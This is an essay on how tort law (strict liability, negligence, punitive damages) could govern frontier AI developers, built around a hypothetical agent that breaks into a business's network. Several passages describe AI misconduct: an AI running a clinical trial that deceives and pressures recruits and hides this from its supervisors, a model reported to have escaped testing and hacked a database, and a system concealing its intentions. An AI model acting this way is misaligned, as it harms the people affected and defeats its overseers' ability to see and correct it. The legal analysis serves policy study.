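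The developers have supplied much of the evidence that frontier AI is dangerous. In 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A developer would answer that its executives were warning about future systems, and that blasting differs from AI because everyone knows what an explosion does. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly contrasts dynamite, which causes harm within predictable limits, with AI systems, which can surprise the experts who built them. This unpredictability could hurt Calder's case, because the newer test requires a foreseeable risk, but it could also help, because developers cannot easily remove a risk they cannot predict.

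On reasonable care, Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. Under the newer test, however, courts assume that everyone is careful, including users. If most of the danger comes from criminals, or from developers who skip well-known tests, a judge may decide that ordinary negligence law can handle it. A federal appeals court reasoned in roughly this way in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. It refused to apply strict liability because careful handling would have prevented the leak. The Illinois Courts' notes on jury instructions cite that case and another that refused to treat the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, as abnormally dangerous. A judge who follows these decisions might well hesitate to treat making software as abnormally dangerous.

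The requirement that the activity be uncommon may be the hardest to meet. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, points out that under the newer Restatement even one company's activity can count as common if it is "pervasive within the community", as a gas company's pipelines are. Only a few companies train frontier models, but AI models are now in phones, offices and schools, so the result could depend on whether the judge looks at a model's training or its use. Courts have found fireworks displays, pesticide spraying and the transport of hazardous substances to be common, although some have found pesticide spraying uncommon.

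Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, thinks courts should stop exempting common activities from strict liability. A dangerous activity does not become safer because many people do it, and the exemption leaves out the activities that injure the most people. He found no other country with such a rule, and traced the American one to the advisers who worked on the first Restatement in 1938.

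Even under a favorable ruling, the newer rule would cover physical harm, including property damage like Calder's, but not purely financial losses like those of the victims in the internet scam Weil describes.

*‘Strict liability’*, Desai's November 2026 article for The Conversation, also suggests that courts could treat AI like explosives. Weil believes the existing test points towards strict liability once a judge understands the risks, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that applying it to software would seem "weird" to judges and that he did not consider it the most likely outcome. That seems right. The argument is respectable, but a judge who wanted to reject it could cite plenty of legal authority.

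### Precautions that courts cannot judge, and releases that are not worth the risk

Weil's claim that strict liability would lead to better precautions relies on an argument from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which compared how the two rules affect a company's behavior.

Under negligence, a company has a financial reason to take the precautions that a court would look for. Courts miss many other precautions because they cannot observe them, do not know they exist or cannot estimate their benefits. Shavell's later article gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. The firm may keep using the crane because a victim would struggle to prove that it needed a new one. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the accident whether or not the victim can prove this, so it will replace the crane if that costs less than the accidents it would prevent. The court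 has to know what harm the firm caused, but not how the firm should have prevented it.

Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity takes place. Careful taxi drivers still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence they owe nothing for these accidents, so fares do not include the cost of the injuries. Under strict liability fares include that cost, so they rise and people take fewer rides. An AI developer facing strict liability might likewise charge more for its agent, restrict what the agent can do or delay its release.

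A simple example shows both effects. A developer is about to release an agent that, without precautions, has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm to outsiders. Standard testing costs $0.3 million and reduces the chance to 1%. Adding an unfamiliar precaution on top of testing costs another $0.4 million and reduces it to 0.4%, but no court would know to require it. Expected harm is the chance of harm multiplied by its size.

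| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Cost to society | Developer's cost under negligence | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Standard testing | $0.3m | $1.0m | $1.3m | $0.3m | $1.3m |
| Both | $0.7m | $0.4m | $1.1m | $0.7m | $1.1m |

Under negligence, the developer does only the standard testing. That meets the standard of care, so the developer owes nothing if the agent causes harm, and the further precaution would only add to its costs. The cost to society is $1.3 million, of which outsiders bear $1 million. Under strict liability, the developer takes both precautions, because spending another $0.4 million reduces its expected damages by $0.6 million. The cost to society falls to $1.1 million.

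Now suppose the release is worth $0.8 million to the developer before any of these costs, and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence, the developer spends $0.3 million on testing, releases the agent and makes $0.5 million. Society loses $0.5 million, because the release costs $1.3 million in total but is worth only $0.8 million. Under strict liability, releasing the agent would cost the developer at least $1.1 million, so the developer would not do so.

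Better-informed courts would not entirely solve this. If judges learned about the unfamiliar precaution and required it, a developer liable only for negligence would spend $0.7 million and still make $0.1 million from a release that cost society $1.1 million. To deter the release, courts would have to find that the release itself was careless, and Weil expects them to avoid that question.

The example assumes that the developer knows the odds. A developer whose executives think the risk is close to zero will act as if its expected damages are close to zero, whichever rule applies. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. The developer would then have to persuade an insurer to cover it, and the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or enough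 capital to cover itself, couldn't release the model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation.

Victims' behavior also complicates the comparison. Shavell showed in 1980 that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives. If the developer always pays, Calder has less reason to keep her freezer controls off the internet, though a court could reduce her award if it found her careless. Shavell thinks this rarely matters when people risk injury or death, because they will protect themselves anyway, but he makes an exception for property damage. That exception may matter for AI, since many break-ins will succeed partly because of the victim's poor security.

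Other scholars doubt that strict liability suits every case. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it can leave potential victims worse off if it raises their insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth. This seems more worrying for customers, who would pay for a developer's coverage through higher prices, than for strangers like Calder. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue favors strict liability for some uses of AI but not for financial and legal advice.

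### Punitive damages for catastrophes too large to compensate

Strict liability works only if the developer can pay. Weil told AXRP that the largest liability policies seem to cover around $10 billion, which is roughly the value that American regulators put on 1,000 lives. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it no reason to care whether a catastrophe kills one million people or two million, and no one could sue if it killed everyone.

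Weil's solution is to charge the developer for the risk earlier, when the same kind of failure causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law review article that sets out the full proposal, Weil calls this pulling forward the expected liability.

If a flaw in a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 million, and a developer that had to bear it would spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the developer could never pay $1 trillion. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident, which Weil calls a warning shot. If a court adds $100 million in punitive damages in that case, the developer's expected payment is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

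Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the hundred people harmed, that would give each of them $20 million on top of compensation. This simple calculation leaves out the chance that no warning case would ever occur. If that chance were 50%, the total extra award would have to be $4 billion to cover the whole risk.

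The size of the award should also depend on whether preventing the smaller harm would have made the catastrophe less likely. A system that deceives its supervisors suggests a wider danger, unlike a chatbot that gets a restaurant's address wrong. Weil says in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the jury should use the risk a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, given what the developer knew or should have known.

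Experts disagree widely about that number. If one witness puts the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe at one in a million and another at one in 10,000, the award in the first example could be $100 million or $10 billion. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed limiting the jury's discretion with a fixed formula based on a checklist of danger signs. Weil considers the formula too arbitrary. He argues that juries' errors matter little as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. He adds that regulators have to estimate the same risks before anything has gone wrong. These are fair points, but a single award could bankrupt a company even if juries are right on average.

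Existing law is a serious obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks most victims of AI could not prove. The award in his clinical trial example is also 200 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. A state could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness but could not override the constitutional limit.

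Weil prefers legislation to a series of court rulings because developers need to know the rule before they decide what to release. Several states have considered bills to change AI liability, though punitive damages on this scale would go further than removing the need to prove carelessness.

The proposal also depends on how often smaller accidents come before catastrophes. In the first example, there are 10,000 of these accidents for every catastrophe, so each award can be fairly small. With only ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, ten times the largest insurance policies that Weil mentions. He accepts that punitive damages would then do little, and that developers might find cheap ways to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem. His confidence is hard to share, because a system that can hide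 its intentions might cause no smaller accidents first.

### The benefits that developers do not capture

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its models cause, but the developer does not receive all the benefit they create. If a model helps a university laboratory find a new antibiotic, the developer earns a subscription fee and patients get most of the benefit. For this reason, Van der Merwe and colleagues, who think tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, worry that strict liability could hold back innovation.

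If the release in the earlier example also brings $0.5 million in benefits to other people, on top of the $0.8 million it is worth to the developer, its total benefit is $1.3 million. With both precautions, it would cost society $1.1 million, so it is worth making. Strict liability stops it anyway, because the developer compares the $1.1 million cost with only its own $0.8 million benefit.

Weil replies that governments should pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Excusing developers from paying for part of the harm they cause is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one, because it is worth most to the developers that create the most risk. Shavell makes the same argument about blasting. If each job causes $5,000 of harm and brings the community $1,000 in benefits, the firm should pay a net $4,000, which is what it pays under strict liability with a $1,000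 subsidy.

A $0.5 million subsidy also works in the AI example. The developer receives $1.3 million in total, pays $1.1 million, and releases the agent with both precautions. Society gains $0.2 million. Under negligence, the developer would release the agent with only standard testing, which would cost society $1.3 million and reduce the gain to zero.

Weil's reply is convincing if the subsidy exists. A court can impose strict liability by itself, but only a legislature can fund the subsidy, and it would have to decide which models deserve it. Weil notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on AI subsidies, though he accepts that people can dispute how well they are targeted. Without a subsidy, the better rule depends on the size of the benefits and harms. If the release brought $1 million in benefits to other people, a negligence rule would leave society $0.5 million better off,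 while strict liability would block the release and produce no gain.

The problem is probably worst for developers that give their models away. They may capture very little of the benefit, and they have no price to raise to cover damages. Kahn lists the possible effect on open-source AI among the main drawbacks of strict liability. Weil thinks the developer of an open model could plausibly be liable when someone uses a modified version to do harm, so a subsidy for open models might have to be large.

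## The case for tort law as a supplement to regulation

Weil would make liability the main tool for governing frontier AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort suits matter now, while developers face few other rules, and would remain useful alongside a proper regulator. But they don't think suits could replace one, and if they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation.

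### What lawsuits add

The simplest reason to use tort law is that it already applies. Calder can sue over her freezers without waiting for Congress. In 2024, when the United States had very little regulation of frontier AI, van der Merwe and colleagues saw tort law as a possible stopgap. Josephine Wolff, who has written on the limits of liability and insurance as tools for AI safety, told EconoFact (2026) that the idea appeals to people in technology policy because technology moves quickly and lawmaking slowly. She considers that a fair point.

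Even once regulation exists, courts can adapt more easily than agencies. An agency has to write its rule before the harm occurs, often knowing less about the technology than the companies do, whereas a court looks at one accident after it happens. If a rule written for chatbots does not mention agents that can log in to other people's computers, a jury can still decide whether the developer tested Calder's agent well enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues share the view that it is harder for an industry to capture many courts than one agency.

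Lawsuits give developers another reason to obey regulations. Suppose a developer is required to test each AI agent on a closed network but skips the test. If the regulator has a 10% chance of noticing and would impose a $5 million fine, the expected fine is $500,000. If skipping the test also adds a 2% chance of a $50 million judgment, the expected cost triples to $1.5 million. Such a judgment is a realistic risk because courts treat the violation of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence.

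Tort law can also require more than regulations do. Courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, so a developer that follows every rule may still be negligent if it omits a safeguard that all its competitors use. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of proposals to make compliance a complete defense, because developers would have less reason to go beyond the rules and safety practices could stop improving while they are still immature.

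These are arguments for having both liability and regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, complains that some libertarians on the right now call for liability as if it were a reason not to regulate. He supports liability himself, and he is right that one does not rule out the other. But he goes too far in calling liability "pointless" without suitable regulation, since Calder already has a claim.

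### Where tort law falls short

Van der Merwe and colleagues share several worries Weil acknowledges, including harms that nobody can trace, harms with no obvious plaintiff and damages too large for a company to pay. They add that tort law develops slowly because judges can clarify it only when suitable cases reach them, most viable claims settle first, and a final judgment may take years or even decades. By the time a court rules on Calder's agent, the developer may have replaced it several times.

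Liability also depends on each developer's estimate of the danger, so it deters overconfident developers least. Suppose five developers could each make $10 million by releasing the same kind of agent, and each expects to pay for any harm. The true expected harm is $15 million per agent, so none of them should release it. Their estimates are $5 million, $12 million, $15 million, $18 million and $25 million. These are right on average, but the most optimistic developer still releases its agent. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and overpays. A regulation that required the same precautions of every developer would not depend on their estimates.

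### Courts acting before regulators

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, law professors at the University of Virginia and New York University, are more confident about courts. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), they argue that judges can deal with many AI harms by using existing tort rules or adjusting them slightly. A common objection is that nobody can look inside an AI model to see why it acted as it did. They reply that negligence depends on whether the company behaved reasonably, and product liability depends on whether the design was defective. A court can therefore judge Calder's developer by its tests and safeguards without learning why the agent chose a fish wholesaler.

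They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation to AI, depending on the use and the harm. They think the harder question is whether courts can apply such different rules to what looks like one technology. This is especially awkward with frontier models, because the same model might draft a letter and run a warehouse's freezers.

In November 2026 the two discussed their work on the Technology Policy Institute's podcast episode *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*. The title is correct in that victims have already sued and judges have let some claims proceed. But a prominent case against the chatbot company Character.AI was settled, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) makes a narrower claim about medical devices. She thinks tort suits can produce information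 and deter harm, especially while the Food and Drug Administration is still developing a new system for monitoring AI devices after they go on sale, which is close to the idea of a stopgap.

### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the 2024 article, has since developed his own position in much more detail in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He defends negligence as the main rule for frontier developers, partly because it covers so much. Product liability generally concerns products that a company has sold or distributed, so it may not cover a model that escapes during testing, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026 when it hacked another company's database. Negligence law covers such escapes, and it also covers a developer that lets criminals steal a dangerous model.

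Weil expects courts to avoid asking whether releasing an AI model was itself careless. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone. He accepts that judges would not ask whether a truck driver should have taken a shorter route, because society tolerates the ordinary risks of driving, but he doubts that they would be as lenient about a dangerous AI release. He found no developer that had argued in its defense that its model's behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. His argument is a good reply to Weil, although a court can more easily condemn a drug that helps nobody than a model with millions of satisfied users.

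Ramakrishnan also doubts that subsidies would keep strict liability from discouraging useful products. Suppose 100 people ask a model for code that probes a network for weaknesses. Ninety-nine want to protect their own networks and one is a thief. A developer that must pay for the theft has a reason to refuse all of them, and it would receive a general subsidy whether it refused or not. Only a subsidy for that capability would help, and he thinks a legislature is unlikely to create one.

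His claim that negligence works better when a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe is less convincing. In one example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion in harm. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of that harm, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so it chooses the basic program, which has a total expected cost of $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced one and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

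Under negligence, the developer would choose the advanced program if that satisfied a court, because it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages. But if the court required the comprehensive program, the developer would do better to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy. On Ramakrishnan's figures, negligence would lead a developer that cared only about money to adopt the advanced program at most, although he thinks it would encourage the comprehensive one too.

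### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law is too demanding if victims must identify a missed precaution even when a model has behaved egregiously, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. The victim's family could probably find evidence of carelessness eventually, but the expense reduces what they can expect from a settlement and may deter them from suing. They may also struggle to find an expert witness, because many specialists used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models.

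He proposes that courts treat such behavior as a malfunction. Proof of a malfunction would be enough evidence for a jury to decide whether the developer breached its duty of care. The jury would be allowed, but not required, to find a breach even without evidence about the developer's tests. Courts already allow a similar inference under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is of a kind that usually results from carelessness. Many states have a comparable rule for products that plainly fail.

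In a stronger version, the judge would also shift the burden of persuasion, so the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. If the evidence were evenly balanced, Calder would lose under the milder version and win under the stronger one.

Courts would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. They could ask whether the behavior would have been a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, or whether it violated clear expectations of safety. Calder's agent easily meets the first test, because a person who broke into her network to look for bank details would be committing a crime. A model's subtle mistake in an engineering calculation probably would not meet the first test and might not meet the second.

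| Rule | What Calder must show about the developer's care | Result if the jury believes the developer was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Evidence that it failed to take reasonable care | She loses |
| Malfunction doctrine, milder version | Nothing beyond the malfunction, but the jury may still want more | She loses |
| Malfunction doctrine, stronger version | Nothing beyond the malfunction, and the developer must prove it was careful | She loses |
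| Strict liability | Nothing | She wins |

The doctrine would matter most for smaller claims, which lawyers turn down when hiring experts would cost more than the case is worth. If the break-in itself were enough evidence of carelessness, a lawyer might take such a case. The doctrine should also help Calder survive a motion to dismiss, which comes before she has seen the developer's files.

She would still have to prove causation, which in a negligence case means showing that the developer's carelessness, and not just its agent, caused her loss. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz* (1998), a federal appeals court let a factfinder infer causation when the defendant's negligence had increased the risk of exactly the kind of accident that followed. But a plaintiff who relied on the malfunction alone would have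 little other evidence of carelessness, so a judge might be less willing to relax the requirement for her.

The doctrine could also reduce what the public learns from lawsuits, because plaintiffs would have less need to search a developer's records. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks it would be wrong to impose extra costs on a victim for everyone else's benefit. He also expects plaintiffs to keep searching, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can greatly increase damages.

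Ramakrishnan makes a separate proposal for losses that negligence law often doesn't cover. Suppose the agent had explored Calder's database without damaging anything, and she had paid investigators $200,000 to find out what it had done. She would probably recover nothing in tort. He proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. New York's highest court took a roughly similar step in 2023, when it let the victim of an employee's fraud sue an investment bank for supervising the employee carelessly.

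### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan mainly warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from looking for risks. Suppose a safety team gives the agent 1,000 practice tasks and it breaks into an outside network in three of them. The team records the result, and the developer improves the safeguards and releases the agent. If the agent later hacks Calder, her lawyer can request the record in discovery, which would not exist if the developer had never run the test. The record helps her prove causation because it shows that the agent was capable of such a break-in. It also shows that the developer knew about the danger, and a jury that thinks the developer recklessly ignored it may award punitive damages.

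Companies also have reason to avoid testing because bad results can frighten customers as well as lead to lawsuits. In other industries, regulators counteract both pressures by requiring companies to test their products or report dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks frontier AI has no comparable system, which is especially worrying because the companies have so much of the expertise that perhaps nobody else will investigate a new risk if they do not.

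Lawmakers have addressed this problem in other fields. Most states protect hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors from discovery so that doctors will discuss mistakes frankly, and some give companies a similar privilege for voluntary environmental audits. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident as proof of negligence or a defect, partly to avoid discouraging such improvements. The rule would cover a fix the developer made after the agent hacked Calder, but not the tests the developer ran before the release.

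These laws show that lawmakers believed the problem existed, but not how large it is. Companies' instructions to their staff are more direct evidence. Investigators of General Motors' faulty ignition switches, for example, found that the company had advised employees not to write words such as "defect". But a company can avoid such words and still run the tests, and it may be worried about regulators and journalists as well as plaintiffs.

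Much of the scholarship that Ramakrishnan cites concerns toxic chemicals, where Wagner and others have explained why a company may rationally choose ignorance. They make a strong case about incentives, but they do not show how many tests companies would have run without the threat of lawsuits. Ramakrishnan also cites evidence that lawsuits produce information, including a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds that found private lawyers' investigations help start car recalls.

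AI developers still publish some unwelcome results. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of its models had reached that point. Fear of lawsuits did not stop these disclosures, but it may have prevented others, and outsiders have no good way to count them.

### Whether strict liability would help

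A record of the developer's carelessness should matter less under strict liability. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore suggested strict liability for certain risks as one of three possible remedies. The other two were to require developers to investigate and document risks, and to treat such records as evidence of care.

Ramakrishnan now considers strict liability a partial solution at best. Damaging records could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would also help plaintiffs more, because they would no longer have to prove breach. A developer might then prefer to publish a model for anyone to run rather than keep it on its own servers, where logs might show that an attacker had used it. Without such logs, the victim of a cyberattack would struggle to show which model was involved. Under negligence, a jury could at least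 treat the riskier form of release as careless.

Negligence law can also make a company liable for failing to test. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to an OpenAI chatbot, alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. Both sides evidently thought that good testing would help OpenAI's defense.

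A simple example shows how these effects combine. An agent has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident, and testing it and fixing the faults would reduce this to 5%. If an accident happened anyway, the test records would give the victim a 60% chance of proving carelessness and winning $10 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. Without records, the victim could win only compensation, and the chance of proving carelessness would be 30% if juries tended to excuse a failure to test, or 80% if they tended to condemn it. The table shows the developer's expected damages. In the last column, victims of an untested agent can trace the accident to it only half the time.

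| Rule | Tests and fixes | No tests | No tests, and harder to trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, juries excuse a failure to test | $0.60m | $0.30m | $0.15m |
| Negligence, juries condemn it | $0.60m | $0.80m | $0.40m |
| Strict liability | $0.80m | $1.00m | $0.50m |

Whether liability encourages a developer to test depends largely on whether victims can find out what hurt them. When they always can, testing reduces the developer's expected damages under strict liability, and also under negligence if juries condemn a failure to test. When accidents are hard to trace, the developer expects to pay less by not testing, whichever rule applies and however strict the jury. Not testing then saves it more under strict liability than under negligence with demanding juries, but less than under negligence with lenient ones. Neither rule is therefore clearly better at encouraging tests.

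Legislatures could increase the penalties for developers that fail to look for harms their systems cause. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer has injured someone and did not make reasonable efforts to discover and disclose the incident, or did not hire independent evaluators. For the worst catastrophes, he would consider making directors and officers personally liable. But a developer would face these penalties only after a victim had sued successfully, so they would have the least effect when harm is hard to trace.

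He doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and to let independent experts check their work before anyone is hurt. In September 2024, he had argued in The Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that such capabilities are emerging. A legal duty to test would also help Calder, because the developer would either have records to hand over or have to explain to a jury why it had none.

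## The case against regulating companies through lawsuits

Weil, Wagner and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much tort law should do, but all want lawsuits to change how companies behave. Skeptics object that nobody elected the people who bring these cases, and that courts are a clumsy and expensive way to make products safer. Some add that lawsuits are especially poorly suited to regulating AI development.

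### Whether a lawsuit is a democratic act

Suppose a jury finds that Calder's developer should have tested its agent on a closed network. Every other developer then has a reason to do the same, and millions of users may get a slower or more expensive product. Calder sued because her freezers failed, and her lawyer took the case because it might pay. A legislator who voted for the same rule would have to defend it at the next election. Calder, her lawyer and the jurors won't have to, and neither will the judge if she sued in federal court, where judges hold office for life.

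Shapiro asks whether such a process should be called democratic. He sorts ideas of democracy by how "political" they are. In the most political view, democracy is a procedure for deciding together how the state should use its power. This view holds that people will keep disagreeing about rights and justice, so today's losers must have a chance to win later. Less political views also count activities such as public discussion as democratic, or treat a particular outcome, such as social equality, as part of democracy even if the majority doesn't want it.

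Lawsuits fit the political view badly. Jurors exercise state power, but so few civil cases reach them that Shapiro thinks a defense of litigation based mainly on juries would be nearly obsolete. The parties can only try to persuade a judge, who usually just decides what they owe each other. The political view is more plausible for suits against the government by groups that legislatures ignore, but Calder's suit is an ordinary private dispute.

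Defenders of litigation therefore tend to change what they mean by democracy. Sometimes they call a lawsuit democratic because an elected legislature may use what it reveals. They also stretch the idea of participation. Lahav, for example, says people can participate in a class action by following it in the news. Yet in a chapter about self-government, she opposes letting claimants vote on settlements in mass-injury cases, because she thinks voting would stifle reasoned argument.

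A Texas abortion law creates a harder problem for scholars who defend private enforcement as democratic. It bans most abortions once a fetal heartbeat is detectable, and only private lawsuits can enforce it. If citizen participation makes private enforcement democratic, this law qualifies, since an elected legislature passed it and people with no connection to the abortion can sue. Some of these scholars still call the law anti-democratic. Shapiro thinks it would be more candid to call it too democratic, because it sacrifices the impartial administration of justice to popular participation.

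Shapiro thinks the label matters because it invites people to compare courts with government agencies, and courts will fare worse. Critics of mass-injury cases say plaintiffs' lawyers negotiate settlements that bring them large fees and their clients very little. Some scholars would fix this by having courts handle such cases more as an agency would. But if the work suits an agency, voters may reasonably ask why an actual agency, which answers to elected officials, should not do it. Shapiro would rather defend litigation for what it does best, which is to judge whether one person has wronged another under rules that apply to everyone. He would also make courts more accountable to elected institutions.

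Lahav has a good reply, although it would mean dropping the idea that suing is a form of self-government and relying on her argument about transparency. She claimed only that lawsuits have democratic value, not that courts are more democratic than legislatures. Voters who do not know that a product is dangerous cannot tell their representatives what to do about it, so even the most political kind of democracy needs that information. Shapiro accepts this argument in principle and questions only how much the information helps people govern themselves.

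She could add that elected legislatures have the last word, since a state legislature can usually change tort law with an ordinary statute. Maine's legislators, for example, could replace the rule in Calder's case. Overruling a court takes time and votes, so the court's choice still matters, but a tort ruling is much less final than a ruling on the Constitution. Many states also elect their judges. Shapiro, who writes mainly about federal courts, even cites Miriam Seifter's argument that many state legislatures represent the majority less well than state courts do.

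### Case-by-case decisions, lay juries and legal fees

Critics use the phrase "regulation by litigation" for lawsuits that aim to change how a whole industry behaves, such as those against tobacco companies and gun makers. Law professors Richard Epstein and Peter Schuck are among the best known of these critics. The critics argue largely by comparing courts with the legislatures and agencies that could regulate instead.

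A court considers one accident at a time. The jury in Calder's case would hear a great deal about her freezers, but probably nothing from the businesses that use the same agent to find holes in their own security. Those businesses would be worse off if the developer made the agent refuse more requests. An agency can consult all of them, hire engineers and revise a rule that works badly.

Juries can also disagree. If a jury in Maine finds the agent's safeguards inadequate and a jury in Ohio approves the same safeguards, only one victim gets paid, and the developer still doesn't know what the law requires. A jury may misunderstand the technical evidence, and some mass litigation has pursued scientific claims that turned out to be wrong.

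In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball applies these objections to AI. He worries that judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first real standards for AI development, in whatever cases happened to come up. He thinks one bad ruling could set the American industry back by much more than a month while it competes with China.

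He also thinks plaintiffs tend to sue the richest defendant, who may not be the most at fault. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that used models made by Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus and someone got hurt, the easiest company to sue would be Anthropic, however small its part in the harm.

Ball reports that about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, and that most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. He contrasts this with the federal program for people injured by vaccines, which pays them without an ordinary lawsuit and delivers an estimated 85%. At these rates, $1.8 million spent by a defendant and its insurers would give the victim about $900,000 through the courts and $1.53 million through a program like the one for vaccines.

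Uncertainty about liability can also make insurance unaffordable. According to Ball, vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and towns struggled to buy coverage in the 1980s. Many states later capped some kinds of damages and tightened the rules on scientific evidence, which he thinks made the system more predictable.

These are serious objections, but they compare real courts with a rather idealized agency. An agency can't consult the people affected by a danger until it knows about the danger, and as Wagner pointed out, manufacturers may not disclose it. The argument about inconsistent juries is also weaker than it looks, because two juries may have seen different evidence and, as Weil argues, their errors matter less if they average out. The objection about the cost of litigation is harder to answer.

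### Whether product liability makes products safer

A. Mitchell Polinsky, an economist at Stanford Law School, and Steven Shavell, the economist who defended strict liability for common activities, turned the point about cost into a general argument in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They concluded that product liability probably does more harm than good for many widely sold products, even assuming that courts apply the law without bias and get damages right on average.

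Their main point is that we should credit product liability only with what it adds to other protections. A carmaker loses customers if its cars are dangerous, and it also has to meet federal safety standards. If these pressures have already made a car fairly safe, the threat of lawsuits may make it only slightly safer. The same reasoning applies to compensation, because health insurance and public programs would pay many injured people's bills anyway.

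Liability also raises prices. A higher price can signal that a product is risky, but this is useful only if buyers would otherwise underestimate the risk. The price also has to cover legal costs and damages for pain and suffering. Polinsky and Shavell regard these damages as a kind of compulsory insurance that most people would not choose to buy. Some customers will therefore go without a product that is worth more to them than it costs to make, even including the cost of accidents.

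They judged the effect on safety from studies of a few widely sold products, including cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine. Product liability had not measurably improved the safety of any of them. They also found that the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar a victim receives. They estimated that plaintiffs filed about 79,000 product liability cases in 2006, although they had to extrapolate the state-court total from nine states.

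Goldberg, the torts scholar who thinks the state owes its citizens a means of redress, and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham replied in the same journal with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They called the evidence scant. Much of it was stories about products that lost sales after reports of injuries, and they considered the safety studies inconclusive.

They also pointed out that the argument would eliminate more law than the term "product liability" might suggest. Lawyers often use the term to mean only the special rules on defective products that courts developed in the 1960s. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning doesn't depend on those rules, so it would apply equally to a customer who could prove that a manufacturer had been careless. Goldberg and Zipursky wrote that, for widely sold products, accepting the argument would leave customers with fewer rights than they had under an 1842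 English decision that let only direct buyers sue a careless seller.

The two sides disagree partly about who bears the burden of proof. Polinsky and Shavell treat the failure to find a safety benefit as a reason to doubt product liability law. Goldberg and Zipursky reply that few areas of law could survive if their defenders had to prove their benefits statistically. They have a point, since the effect of lawsuits on accidents is hard to isolate. Cars became safer for many reasons at once, including better roads and new regulations, and a study could easily miss a modest effect of liability. But a large effect should have been easier to find, and defenders of product liability cannot assume that one exists.

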